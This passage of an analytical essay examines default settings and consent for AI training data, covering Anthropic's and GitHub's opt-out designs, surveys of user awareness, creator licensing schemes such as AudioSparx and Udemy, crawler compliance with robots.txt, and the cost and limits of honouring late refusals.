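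Existing users learned of the change from a pop-up that Anthropic began showing on 28 August 2025. The news site TechYes describes a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. A switch below the button, in smaller print, allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions, and it was already on.

Anthropic postponed the new policy's effective date from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, existing users had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

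The pop-up therefore partly resembled a prompted choice. Everyone who kept using Claude had seen the screen, and anyone who ignored it and stopped using Claude gave Anthropic no new chats to train on. But anyone who pressed "Accept" without touching the switch had agreed to training, so for people who wanted to get back to their work, the pop-up operated much like an opt-out scheme.

The switch also determines how long Anthropic keeps the data. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) sets the period at five years for people who allow training and 30 days for those who don't. A user who allows training with a careless click therefore has their chats kept about 60 times as long. The new terms cover only new chats and old ones that the user resumes, and deleting a chat keeps it out of future training.

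Anthropic said real conversations would help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. Both are plausible reasons to ask for the data, but they don't explain why Anthropic set the switch to "on". It could have made the same case to users with the switch off, but it would probably have received fewer chats.

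### GitHub's notice

GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs a website where programmers store and share code. Its assistant, Copilot, suggests code as they type and answers questions about it. Until 2026, GitHub said it didn't use data from any Copilot plan for training, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026).

On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that it would start training on what users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans typed and received, unless they opted out. According to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the change would take effect on 24 April, so users had 30 days to opt out before training on their data could begin. Opting out stops only later collection for training, so someone who heard about the change in June could not take back what they had typed in May.

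The data include the code around the user's cursor, comments, file names and how the user moves through a project. GitHub promises not to train on private code "at rest", meaning code stored on its servers. But Copilot has to read private code to help with it, and GitHub may train on what Copilot reads. A programmer could easily take the promise to mean that GitHub wouldn't train on any of their private code.

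GitHub handled earlier refusals well. Anyone who had already told it not to collect their data for product improvement stayed out of training without doing anything. Meta, by contrast, made Europeans object again in 2025 if it hadn't confirmed their first objection. But GitHub also relied on choices users had made under different terms. Some had left the old setting alone while GitHub was still promising not to train, and from April GitHub treated that inaction as permission to train.

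Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise are exempt. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free are also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026), so some people who pay nothing have a more protective default than subscribers do.

An employee's personal account can still cause problems for an employer. Washington State University didn't want to depend on each programmer finding the training setting, so its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

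GitHub says it first built its models from public code and hand-made examples, then added data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company. Programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages, though GitHub doesn't say how many more. This is some evidence that data from real use improves the product. It also shows that GitHub could make progress with data from Microsoft employees, though they may work quite differently from students or hobbyists.

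GitHub also defends the default as established industry practice. The comparison by King and colleagues supports that claim, but common practice is a weak justification, since each company that adopts the default makes it easier for the next one to defend it the same way.

### How the two designs steer people

The cookie and overdraft cases pointed to five features that can move people towards agreeing. Anthropic's pop-up had more of them than GitHub's setting:

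| Feature | Anthropic's pop-up | GitHub's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | Yes: the switch started on | Yes: GitHub trains until the user changes it |
| Unequal buttons | Yes: a large "Accept" button and a small switch | Not applicable: GitHub didn't make users choose between two buttons |
| Extra steps | One extra click to refuse | Users have to open their settings and find the option under "Privacy" |
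| Repeated asking | No sign of it | No: earlier refusals still count |
| Vague labels | Partly: the heading mentioned only new terms, but the text beside the switch was clear | Partly: "interaction data" can include private code |

GitHub's design has fewer steering features largely because it doesn't require users to answer a question, so having fewer doesn't make it better than Anthropic's. Anthropic required every existing user who wanted to continue to make a choice, and refusing took only a moment once they had noticed the switch. A Copilot user who missed the announcement could work for months without learning that anything had changed.

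Of the tests of meaningful control, Anthropic did better on telling people they had a choice and making that choice easy to act on. Because the switch was preset to on, it is hard to know whether people got the setting they preferred. If Anthropic published the share of users who left it on, that share would include both people who wanted to help and people who never read the small print. Showing the same pop-up to a random group with the switch preset to off would separate the two much better.

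### What a refusal doesn't cover

Opting out of training doesn't stop every use of a conversation. If a Gemini user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including any files in them. Its staff or contractors may review this material, and Google may use it to develop its products and keep it for up to three years. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years, and Wheeler notes that the company may still process content that users submit as feedback after opting out. Reporting a bad answer can therefore partly undo an opt-out, and a frustrated user is unlikely to be thinking about training at that moment.

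Safety checks are another exception. Google may have people examine chats to protect its users and the public, whatever the setting. OpenAI may keep even a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's terms also allow it to process chats that it has flagged for safety review, according to Wheeler. These exceptions make sense because a scammer could otherwise avoid scrutiny by changing a privacy setting. But users may never find out that a harmless chat has set off a filter, so they can't be sure which of their conversations the exceptions cover.

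Gemini's settings also don't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. This probably worries most people less than training on the original text, but it means Google can still use chats for some product development when the settings are off.

### What users know

People can refuse to let their conversations be used for training only if they know they can. For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024, recruited to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They then surveyed 906 people who used chatbots at least once a week, about 93 percent of whom used ChatGPT.

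| Question about the company behind the chatbot | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it use your inputs to build a better version? | 35.8% | 10.5% | 53.8% |
| Can you opt out of this? | 14.1% | 9.4% | 76.5% |

For most ChatGPT users, the right answer to both questions was yes. The exceptions were people who had work accounts or had already opted out, and Claude users, since Claude was still opt-in at the time. These exceptions can't explain why three-quarters of regular users didn't know whether they could opt out.

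Probably no more than about one in seven people in this group had deliberately opted out by the summer of 2024, because only 14.1 percent knew the option existed. The real share could be far lower, although a few people may have changed the setting and forgotten about it. Awareness may have risen since then, as more companies have added on-screen notices.

Few people seem likely to learn about the setting from other users. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analysed 2.5 million posts and comments written between December 2022 and July 2024 on the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Only 1.2 percent were about security or privacy. Of these, 11.1 percent asked for more openness or control, and 22.5 percent raised concerns about how companies use the data, including for training. Those concerns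 appeared in fewer than three in a thousand of all posts and comments. This is a poor measure of how much users care, because people visit such a forum mainly for other reasons.

### What users do when they see the option

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students use a replica of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The material contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers, and the researchers didn't reveal that they were studying privacy. In the first session, none of the students looked for the switches for training and memory, although both worked and were where ChatGPT puts them.

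A few days later the students did similar tasks with an extra panel that opened when they tried to send a message containing certain personal details. The panel offered ways to disguise those details and shortcuts to the two switches. Eight of the ten students noticed the switches, and five used at least one. Four of those five opted out of training.

These students had plenty of technical knowledge, so lack of skill doesn't explain why nobody opted out in the first session. More likely, they were concentrating on their tasks and never thought about the setting. That supports the idea that inaction often reflects inattention rather than contentment. But the study can't show how many people would generally refuse, because it had only ten students, the data weren't their own, and a warning about sensitive information isn't a neutral way to ask.

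Four of the eight people who had noticed the switches left training on, even with the warning in front of them. One said she would opt out, but changed her mind after reading a description like the one ChatGPT gives. Another had already removed most of the personal details and saw no need to refuse. If people divide this way when prompted, some of those who do nothing under an opt-out scheme really do accept training, though probably far fewer than the low number of refusals suggests.

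After opting out of training and turning off memory, one student stopped disguising personal details because he trusted the company to keep its promise. Opting out can make people less careful, which is a problem when the opt-out covers less than they think.

Other users put little trust in the switch. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person rated four of nine privacy controls by imagining a new chatbot with one control at a time and saying how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot.

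The training opt-out did much worse than a button for deleting conversations. The odds of a higher willingness rating were about 0.31 times as high for the opt-out as for the delete button, and the opt-out came last of the nine controls for how protected people felt. People found it less reassuring than a control they understood. The analysis compared the controls with the delete button, so it doesn't show that offering an opt-out puts people off compared with offering nothing.

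Their explanations suggest why. Some didn't know whether training affected only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others doubted that the switch worked, or only realised when asked that a company might train on their most private conversations. Twenty-four objected to giving away something valuable for nothing. Deleting a conversation is easier to picture, and the user can at least see it disappear from the screen.

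Of the people who rated the training opt-out, 14 percent reported having used one in conversations about emotional problems, compared with 46 percent for deletion. This survey comes closer to measuring uptake than the British one, but it relies on self-reports from people with unusually sensitive chats. The numbers are also small. Each person saw four of the nine controls, so roughly 160 people would have seen the opt-out, and the 14 percent who reported using one would be just over 20 people.

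King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require an opt-in scheme for chats. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports experiments that suggest how informed users' consent might be under such a scheme. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Most of those who could choose whether an AI would train on their decisions agreed to it, and most of those offered an explanation of how the AI would use their decisions chose not to read it.

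Those who agreed without reading played much like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they wanted the AI to learn fairness, though people who choose to read may play differently anyway. Decisions in a game reveal far less than a conversation about a divorce, so people might be more reluctant to share their chats.

In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed explanation as on a brief one, so a longer text in Anthropic's pop-up might have taught users little. A switch with no preset answer would at least have made them decide about training before they could press "Accept".

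## Schemes offered to musicians, teachers, video makers and programmers

A music library or a teaching website can email its contributors and often pays them, so it can ask each one before anyone trains AI on their work. Companies rarely publish how many contributors refuse. The four schemes below were all opt-out.

| Scheme | Notice and time allowed | Payment | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSparx, a stock music library (2023) | Artists had the option to refuse; how long they had is unclear | A share of the revenue from the AI product | About 10% of artists |
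| Udemy, a teaching website (2024) | A forum post; about three weeks, then one window a year | A possible share of new revenue | Unknown |
| The Stack, a dataset of public code (2022) | General announcements; four days before the first cut-off | None | 9 programmers by the first cut-off |
| Spawning's register of images | Artists had to find the website themselves | None | 78 million images; number of artists unknown |

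### AudioSparx and Stability AI

In 2023 AudioSparx supplied about 800,000 songs, sound effects and instrument snippets to Stability AI, a London company. Stability AI used them to train Stable Audio, which turns written descriptions into music. AudioSparx's artists could keep their work out, and DailyAI's *Stable Audio produces hi-fidelity AI-generated music* reports that around 10 percent did. It's unclear how many artists had the choice. Some artists have much larger catalogues than others, so the refusals may have removed far more or far less than a tenth of the music.

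The Decoder's *Stability AI's Stable Audio generates high-quality audio from simple text input* reports that artists who stayed in would share in the profits through AudioSparx. It adds that the artists were allegedly asked beforehand if they wanted to make their songs available, which sounds like an opt-in scheme, but Stability AI describes it as an opt-out.

One lawsuit shows that the option to opt out could have little legal force. The musician Jerry Anders, who performs as Anders Manga, sued Stability AI and AudioSparx's owner in December 2025. He alleges that he opted out that year and that the companies kept using his music, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musician Anders Manga (Jerry Anders) files pro se copyright complaint* (2025). In March 2026 the court dismissed his claim against AudioSparx's owner. His ten-year-old licence gave AudioSparx a permanent right to sub-license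 his music for all types of commercial use, and the court decided that this included AI training.

*Anders v. Stability AI US Services Corporation* (2026), an order in which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina refused to change that result, describes other terms of the contract. New artists are "automatically opted-in" to outside distribution deals and have ten days to leave, after which they need AudioSparx's agreement. These terms don't establish how long existing artists had to refuse the Stability AI deal in 2023.

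Anders and AudioSparx still disagree about whether he had a reasonable chance to refuse AI training. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina considered this irrelevant to his copyright claim, because the licence already allowed the use. Anders had submitted public statements by the companies, some describing the programme as opt-in and others as opt-out. In a separate order on legal fees, the court remarked that the companies may be partly responsible for the confusion. Under a contract like his, AudioSparx could offer artists an opt-out, but artists couldn't use copyright law to insist on one.

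Stability AI still uses the AudioSparx library. It trained Stable Audio 3.0, released in May 2026, partly on 806,284 AudioSparx files, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Stability AI launches new audio models that can generate 6-minute music tracks*.

### Udemy's three weeks

Udemy sells more than 250,000 online classes taught by independent instructors. On 21 August 2024 it announced on its community forum that instructors had until 12 September to opt out of its generative AI programme. It added, "If you want to participate, no action is needed!"

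Some instructors heard about the programme only after the deadline. 404 Media's *Massive E-Learning Platform Udemy Gave Teachers a Gen AI 'Opt-Out Window'* describes Katie Stegs, who had a course on Udemy for eight years and learned of the programme from an email welcoming her to it. When she found the setting deep in her account, it was greyed out. She couldn't take the course down either, because her co-creator had uploaded it.

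Udemy said it limited refusals to a set window because removing an instructor's content from its AI tools takes a lot of time. That is a reason to process refusals in batches, but Udemy could still have let instructors register a refusal at any time and acted on it in the next batch.

According to Udemy's help page, instructors who opt out lose its AI tools for creating and managing courses and may miss out on new sources of income. Udemy also warned that opting out could affect how visible their courses were. An employee assured instructors on the forum that search and recommendations would still include the courses of those who opted out, but added that Udemy expected the AI programme to bring more attention to those who took part. That could be a strong reason to stay in for someone who lives on course sales. At least one well-known instructor, the digital artist Hardy Fowler, left the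 site.

### Programmers and The Stack

The Stack is a dataset of computer code from GitHub. BigCode, a research project led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released it on 27 October 2022. BigCode selected code with permissive licences, which let anyone copy and reuse it with few conditions. According to *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, BigCode also wanted to let programmers decide whether AI developers could use their code. To opt out, programmers could submit their GitHub username and email address through a form, and BigCode would remove all their public repositories (collections of project files) from the next version.

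*SantaCoder* (2023) reports that nine people had asked for their code to be removed from the dataset by the first cut-off on 31 October. They had 299 repositories between them, but 161 of these were already excluded because they lacked a permissive licence.

Only nine requests had arrived, but programmers had had just four days to make them. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that "Am I in The Stack", BigCode's tool for checking whether the dataset includes a programmer's code, came out on 15 November. The early requests therefore came from people who had heard the news almost at once and couldn't yet check whether their code was included. More requests followed, and BigCode simplified the process in its next versions. Even a complete count of requests wouldn't give an uptake rate without the number of programmers whose code was in the dataset.

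Permissive licences also make programmers' refusals different from those of musicians or teachers. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion among programmers who work on the NixOS operating system, one contributor objected to the dataset, and another asked why anyone who felt that way would contribute to a project whose licence lets everybody reuse the code. The question is fair, but many people chose their licence before they had any reason to think about AI training. The objector also couldn't refuse alone, because the organisation owned the repositories and only someone with the right permissions could send the request.

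The argument from licences is weaker for the latest version. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, The Stack v3 is still an opt-out scheme, and its full release contains 224 million repositories. Its makers removed files with restrictive licences but kept files in which their software found no licence. The owners of those files have not given the public permission to reuse them.

### Spawning's 78 million pictures

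Spawning, a group founded by the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon, runs a website where artists can search the images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and register a refusal to have their work used for AI training. HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says* quotes the group's announcement that its campaign had opted 78 million artworks out of AI training.

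The 78 million total counts pictures rather than decisions. An illustrator who registers 50 drawings adds 50 to it, while a platform that registers its whole collection could add millions without asking any of the artists. As with Shoptet's template, the bulk entries would have to be counted separately, but the announcement doesn't do this.

If all 78 million pictures in the register came from LAION's dataset of 5.85 billion links, they would make up about 1.3 percent of it. That would be low uptake across the whole dataset, but it could still include a large share of the pictures made by working artists. The dataset also contains vast numbers of product photos and snapshots whose owners have probably never heard of Spawning.

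### Schemes that ask first

Other companies leave creators' work out by default. YouTube's setting that lets outside companies train on a creator's videos is off unless the creator turns it on. In August 2026 the music company BMG licensed its recordings and songs to Suno, an AI music generator, on an opt-in basis for artists and songwriters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists' proposed class action against Suno* (2026).

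Audiosocket, which represents more than 3,000 independent musicians, announced a mixture of the two. According to PYMNTS's *Music Industry Confronts AI Compensation Issue*, it planned to add a compulsory AI tier to its contracts and a separate opt-in tier for generative AI. It would be useful to compare the share of its artists who opted in with the 90 percent who stayed in at AudioSparx, which also represents independent musicians. If the payment and notice were similar, a large gap would suggest that the default accounted for much of the difference.

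A low opt-in rate wouldn't show that creators object to training, because a video maker who has never seen YouTube's setting counts as refusing.

Opt-in is not the rule in the music business, however. According to AI Musicpreneur (2026), a group of creators' organisations complained in an open letter in June 2026 that labels and publishers, after making AI deals, often just email artists and songwriters to say they will be opted in by default.

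### Did creators not know, or did they accept the terms?

In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 percent said that AI companies must ask copyright holders for permission, and 93 percent wanted payment. Polls of authors and visual artists gave similar results, and most of the artists in the robots.txt survey also wanted to block AI crawlers. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex (2024) contrasts the music poll with the 10 percent who opted out at AudioSparx, and concludes that most people don't know they can opt out.

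Newton-Rex knows the AudioSparx scheme well. He led the development of Stable Audio, then resigned from Stability AI because the company considered training on copyrighted work without permission to be fair use (Smith, 2023, *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*). But he now campaigns against opt-out schemes, and his essay gives no evidence about how many AudioSparx artists knew they had a choice.

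The poll also covered a different question, which was whether songwriters wanted to be asked for permission. All of the 95 percent who did could still have said yes, particularly for a fee, without contradicting themselves. But AudioSparx clearly didn't give them what they said they wanted, because an opt-out scheme doesn't wait for permission.

To estimate how far ignorance could explain why 10 percent of AudioSparx's artists refused, suppose that every artist who knew about the option and wanted to refuse did so. If 95 percent wanted to refuse, then only about 11 percent knew they could. That seems too low for a company writing to its own artists about money. If 40 percent knew, about the share of German Instagram users who remembered Meta's notice, then a quarter of those who knew refused.

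The share of objectors among informed artists could be higher than that, because some people who mean to refuse never do. Newton-Rex mentions these people too, along with others who prefer to wait and see because they don't understand what refusing would involve. But most informed artists can have wanted to refuse only if more than 80 percent of all the artists missed the news or many who wanted to refuse failed to act. Some artists probably didn't refuse because they hadn't heard the news, and others because they accepted the terms.

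Ignorance seems to matter more at Udemy, where the notice was easy to miss and the time to respond was short, but the evidence is individual complaints. Stock musicians have described similar problems on a forum run by Envato, a marketplace that emailed them about outside licensing deals. In *Audio authors*, one musician asks for an opt-in button because some people won't see the email. Another had read the email and still couldn't tell whether the deal covered only AI or other licensing as well.

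Udemy is well placed to separate the two explanations because it reopens the choice every year. If many more of the same instructors opted out in the second window, on the same terms, many of them had probably missed the first. Udemy also lets new instructors opt out when they sign up. If they do so much more often than existing instructors did, that would also suggest poor notice, though new instructors may feel differently about AI.

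### What payment changes

Payment gives people a reason to stay in, so the 10 percent refusal rate at AudioSparx isn't directly comparable with rates in schemes that pay nothing. If the artists had received the same notice but no share of the revenue, more than 10 percent would probably have refused to let Stability AI train on their music.

The sums may have been small. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina noted that Anders appears to have earned less than $100 in royalties over ten years with AudioSparx. If Stable Audio hypothetically paid creators $100,000 a year, divided equally among 800,000 files, each file would earn 12.5 cents and a musician with 200 tracks would get $25.

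But even $25 can be enough to persuade a composer to accept, because one musician's refusal makes almost no difference to the model. If Stable Audio is going to compete with stock music anyway, a composer who refuses faces the same competition without the money. Composers may therefore sensibly take their share even if they wish the deal had never happened, so their acceptance doesn't show that musicians as a group would have voted for it.

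The default also affects how well participation rates show whether people consider a payment fair. People have to act to accept an opt-in licence, so a high acceptance rate would be some evidence that they do. High participation in an opt-out scheme is weaker evidence, because it includes people who found the offer just good enough not to bother leaving, and people who never read the email and would have stayed in even without payment.

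## What a refusal achieves once it is made

An instructor who opts out in time, or a site owner who adds the right line to robots.txt, has done everything the scheme requires. The fourth test of meaningful control is whether anything changes as a result. A crawler may ignore the refusal or collect the same work from another site, and a company may have collected the data years earlier. A site that refuses may also lose visitors, which can lead owners who object to training to allow it anyway.

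### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots obey robots.txt files. They varied the rules on their own institution's servers and used the logs to track 130 self-identified bots, and many anonymous ones, for 40 days. Compliance varied by type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, as Mehri and colleagues note in their summary. Some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

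The finding about strictness is bad news for people who refuse AI training, because most of them block a crawler from the whole site, which is about the strictest rule the file can set. But the logs came from a single institution, and crawlers may behave differently on a news site or a shop. A crawler that never checks the file may still avoid forbidden pages, but it can't be following the owner's wishes unless its operator has read the file some other way.

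AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person asks a chatbot to look at a page. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to its page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the visit. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, takes the same position on its own page fetcher. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

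OpenAI and Perplexity have a point, since web browsers also fetch pages on request and nobody expects them to check robots.txt first. But the popular sites that refused ChatGPT-User in 2025 may have achieved nothing, even if their owners were trying to keep pages out of conversations that OpenAI trains on.

An assistant may also open pages that it never mentions in its answer, so the sources it shows don't reliably indicate what it fetched. *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) traces this less visible access. Lawenda counts it among the few studies that measure what crawlers do rather than what website owners ask of them.

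TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots for access, has published figures for the first half of 2026. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* reports that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. PPC Land warns that a newer bot may have a low count of violations only because few site owners know of it and have named it in robots.txt.

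According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its crawler. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on AI and contract law, also says Perplexity ignored robots.txt more than once. Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's account, and Cloudflare isn't neutral because it sells protection against crawlers.

These findings do not show that the large developers' training crawlers generally ignore refusals. Most AI companies say that their bots respect robots.txt, and in the EU they have a legal duty to respect refusals. The worst results are for search crawlers and page fetchers. A refusal addressed to GPTBot or ClaudeBot is therefore probably more reliable than one addressed to an assistant, though the evidence for this is mostly the companies' own statements.

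### What a server can enforce

Network-level blocking doesn't depend on a crawler's compliance, because the server doesn't send the page. In December 2024 Cloudflare connected this blocking to robots.txt. Cloudflare's *Robotcop* (2024) describes a tool that shows customers which AI services follow their robots.txt file and then enforces the file's rules in the network.

According to Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025), customers can also look up individual violations and see which crawler asked for a forbidden page, who operates it, which rule it broke and how often. Such a record is unusual. Someone who objects to Meta's training or switches off a setting in ChatGPT gets none and has to trust the company.

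Blocking works only if the network can identify the crawler making a request. Engineers are therefore developing a system called Web Bot Auth, in which a crawler adds a digital signature to each request and the website checks it against a key published by the crawler's operator. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the proposal on 1 September 2026.

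Chowdhury built a prototype that checks these signatures, along with the crawler's stated purpose and any payment the site requires. The prototype added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request and ran on an ordinary server, so a site owner would not need to route traffic through a company like Cloudflare. The system can't force a crawler to sign, but a site could reserve its most valuable pages for crawlers that do, which would give honest operators a reason to identify themselves.

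All of these measures stop working once the server has sent the page. Chowdhury points out that a signature proves who stated a purpose but not that the statement is true. Only a contract or a law can stop a company from fetching a page for search and then training on it. Blocking therefore protects well against a crawler that only collects training data, since the owner has no reason to let it in, but much less well against one that the owner needs for something else.

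### One photograph on five sites

Robots.txt and network-level blocks are tied to a web address, while a label in a picture's hidden information travels with the file.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a lighthouse, adds a label that refuses AI training, and refuses AI crawlers on her own website. The picture ends up on five sites:

| Where the picture appears | Does the site refuse AI crawlers? | Does the file still carry the label? |
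|---|---|---|
| Her own website | Yes | Yes |
| A newspaper that paid to use it | Yes | No, the newspaper's software removed it |
| A travel blog that reposted the original file | No | Yes |
| A social platform | No | No, the platform strips labels from uploads |
| A forum where someone posted a screenshot | No | No, a screenshot is a new file |

The refusals tied to an address cover two of the copies. The label covers one of those and one other, so together they cover three if developers respect both. That leaves two copies, and a developer needs only one of them to train on the picture. The photographer made no mistake, but to keep the picture out of training she would have to find the other copies and persuade four other people or companies to change what they do.

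The registry that the European Commission has been studying could cover all five copies, though a heavily altered one might escape it.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) searched FineWeb-Edu, a large public dataset of educational web pages, for 50-word passages that also appeared in the *New York Times*. They found such passages in 0.354 percent of the documents. After they removed every page from sites that refused AI crawlers, the share fell to 0.267 percent, so respecting the refusals eliminated only about a quarter of the overlap.

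Many of the remaining matches came from articles that other sites had republished. But a match doesn't always mean that a site's own work got into the data despite its refusal. The share of documents that matched the medical news site Medical Xpress fell only from 0.702 to 0.637 percent, but Medical Xpress had itself republished the matching text from elsewhere, so its refusal could hardly apply to the original publishers.

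### Refusing after the data are collected

Common Crawl has data from as far back as 2008. Its crawler obeys the version of robots.txt in place on the day it visits. A site owner who first blocked it in 2024 prevented new copies, but any older ones stayed in the archive for developers to download. Refusals made through Meta's objection form or GitHub's Copilot setting also take effect only from the time they are made.

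Developers can choose to apply a refusal to pages collected before it was made. *Apertus* (2025) presents a Swiss language model whose developers applied current robots.txt refusals to older crawls. If a site had allowed crawlers in 2015 but refused them by the time the developers checked, they left its old pages out of the training data too. This gives a late refusal much of the effect of an early one, at least for models that the developer hasn't yet trained.

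A developer's check of robots.txt before training doesn't protect everyone. A blogger whose site has disappeared no longer has a robots.txt file to refuse with, although the archive may still hold every post. Someone who refuses a week after the check has to wait for the next model. Site owners can't make the developer check again, so this protection depends on the developer's policy or on a regulator that requires it.

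### Why a trained model can't simply forget

A developer can quickly delete a page from a dataset, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder because the model doesn't store pages separately. Each training example slightly changes a huge number of the model's internal numbers, and the size of each change depends on the changes made by all the earlier examples.

One figure can be removed exactly from an average of a million by subtracting it from the total and dividing again. A trained model has no single amount to subtract, because leaving out one early example would have slightly changed every later training step.

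The sure way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Fan and colleagues note that retraining large models is expensive, even when researchers only want to measure how much some data mattered. A company is unlikely to retrain a model for one photographer, but it could process many refusals together when it trains a new model anyway.

Researchers are also working on cheaper methods than retraining. Unlearning adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain material. It's difficult to confirm that unlearning worked, since the best comparison would be the retrained model that the developer was trying to avoid paying for. Output filters stop a model from repeating protected text but leave the model itself unchanged. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't update the copies on other people's computers.

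### What late refusals cost a developer

A developer might object that filtering old data would make its models worse. Fan and colleagues tested this by training small language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), from scratch on FineWeb-Edu. One model learned from the full dataset, and another from a version with 8 percent fewer tokens, which excluded sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Everything else was the same.

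Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model with all the data scored 42.5 on average and the filtered one 42.8. The researchers then also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had refused, and the average was 42.6. Scores on individual tests are too noisy to be very informative. On one test, the filtered model scored more than five points higher than the model with all the data, which is hard to explain by the missing data.

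The filtered model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and more easily misled by false statements that people had written to fool AI. It also did worse on medicine. The researchers took a filtered model already trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens and continued its training with refused medical pages included. It then scored 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, compared with 61.4 without those pages, and 46.9 instead of 44.5 on a test of facts about health and science. A shorter training run showed no consistent benefit from adding the pages.

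These models are tiny compared with the ones behind today's chatbots, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold at a larger scale. Many more sites have refused since January 2025. The loss in performance could grow if refusals spread to small sites, whose text now seems to make up for what the big publishers withhold. Still, the experiment is good evidence that developers could have respected the refusals in place in early 2025, including late ones, without losing much performance.

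If a model does about as well without any of 1,158 news sites, a developer has little reason to pay for one newspaper's archive as training data, and refusing gives that newspaper little bargaining power. Medical publishers seem to be in a better position. Newspapers may have more to sell when a chatbot needs today's news to answer a question, which is a different use from training.

Refusing also did little to keep the newspaper's reporting out of the model. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 factual questions based on *New York Times* articles. A model trained on the unfiltered data answered 28.9 percent correctly, and one trained on the filtered data answered 27.5 percent. The filtered model was also slightly less likely to reproduce the newspaper's wording. Refusing therefore gives a publisher a little protection against a model copying its sentences, but almost none against a model learning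 what it reported.

### Googlebot, Google-Extended and search

A refusal can also have unwanted effects, especially by making a site harder to find through Google.

An owner who refuses only Google-Extended can keep a page out of Gemini's training without removing it from search results, because Googlebot still fetches it for search.

But Google treats the AI summaries it puts at the top of many search results as part of search, so refusing Google-Extended doesn't keep a page out of the summaries. Refusing Googlebot would, but it would also remove the page from Google's ordinary results, which few sites can accept. Chowdhury reports Cloudflare's estimate that this arrangement gives Google access to about twice as much information as the leading AI companies have.

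Britain's requirement that Google let publishers refuse AI search separately from ordinary search is the clearest regulatory demand so far. It addresses the actual problem, which is that Google ties the two uses together. Cloudflare's rule for multi-purpose crawlers has a similar aim, but Cloudflare can set conditions only for its own customers' sites.

The separation matters because AI summaries seem to reduce visits. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, who made 68,879 Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of cases when a summary appeared and 15 percent when there was none. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent. Chowdhury notes that Pew doesn't claim the summaries caused the difference. Summaries may appear more often when people ask simple questions, which need fewer clicks anyway.

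A study of Wikipedia gives stronger evidence of a cause. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Google's gradual rollout of its summaries to compare language editions, and estimated that the summaries reduced search traffic to the English Wikipedia. A publisher who stays in Google search therefore probably loses some readers to the summaries, but would lose nearly all the readers Google sends by leaving.

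### Traffic to publishers that refuse

Refusing a crawler that only collects training data should hurt a site much less, because such a crawler doesn't send visitors. Cloudflare publishes the number of pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company sends back. In mid-2026 Google's figure was about five, OpenAI's was in the high hundreds, and Anthropic's was just under 2,000. The figures may exaggerate the imbalance, since visits that start in an app often don't show where they came from.

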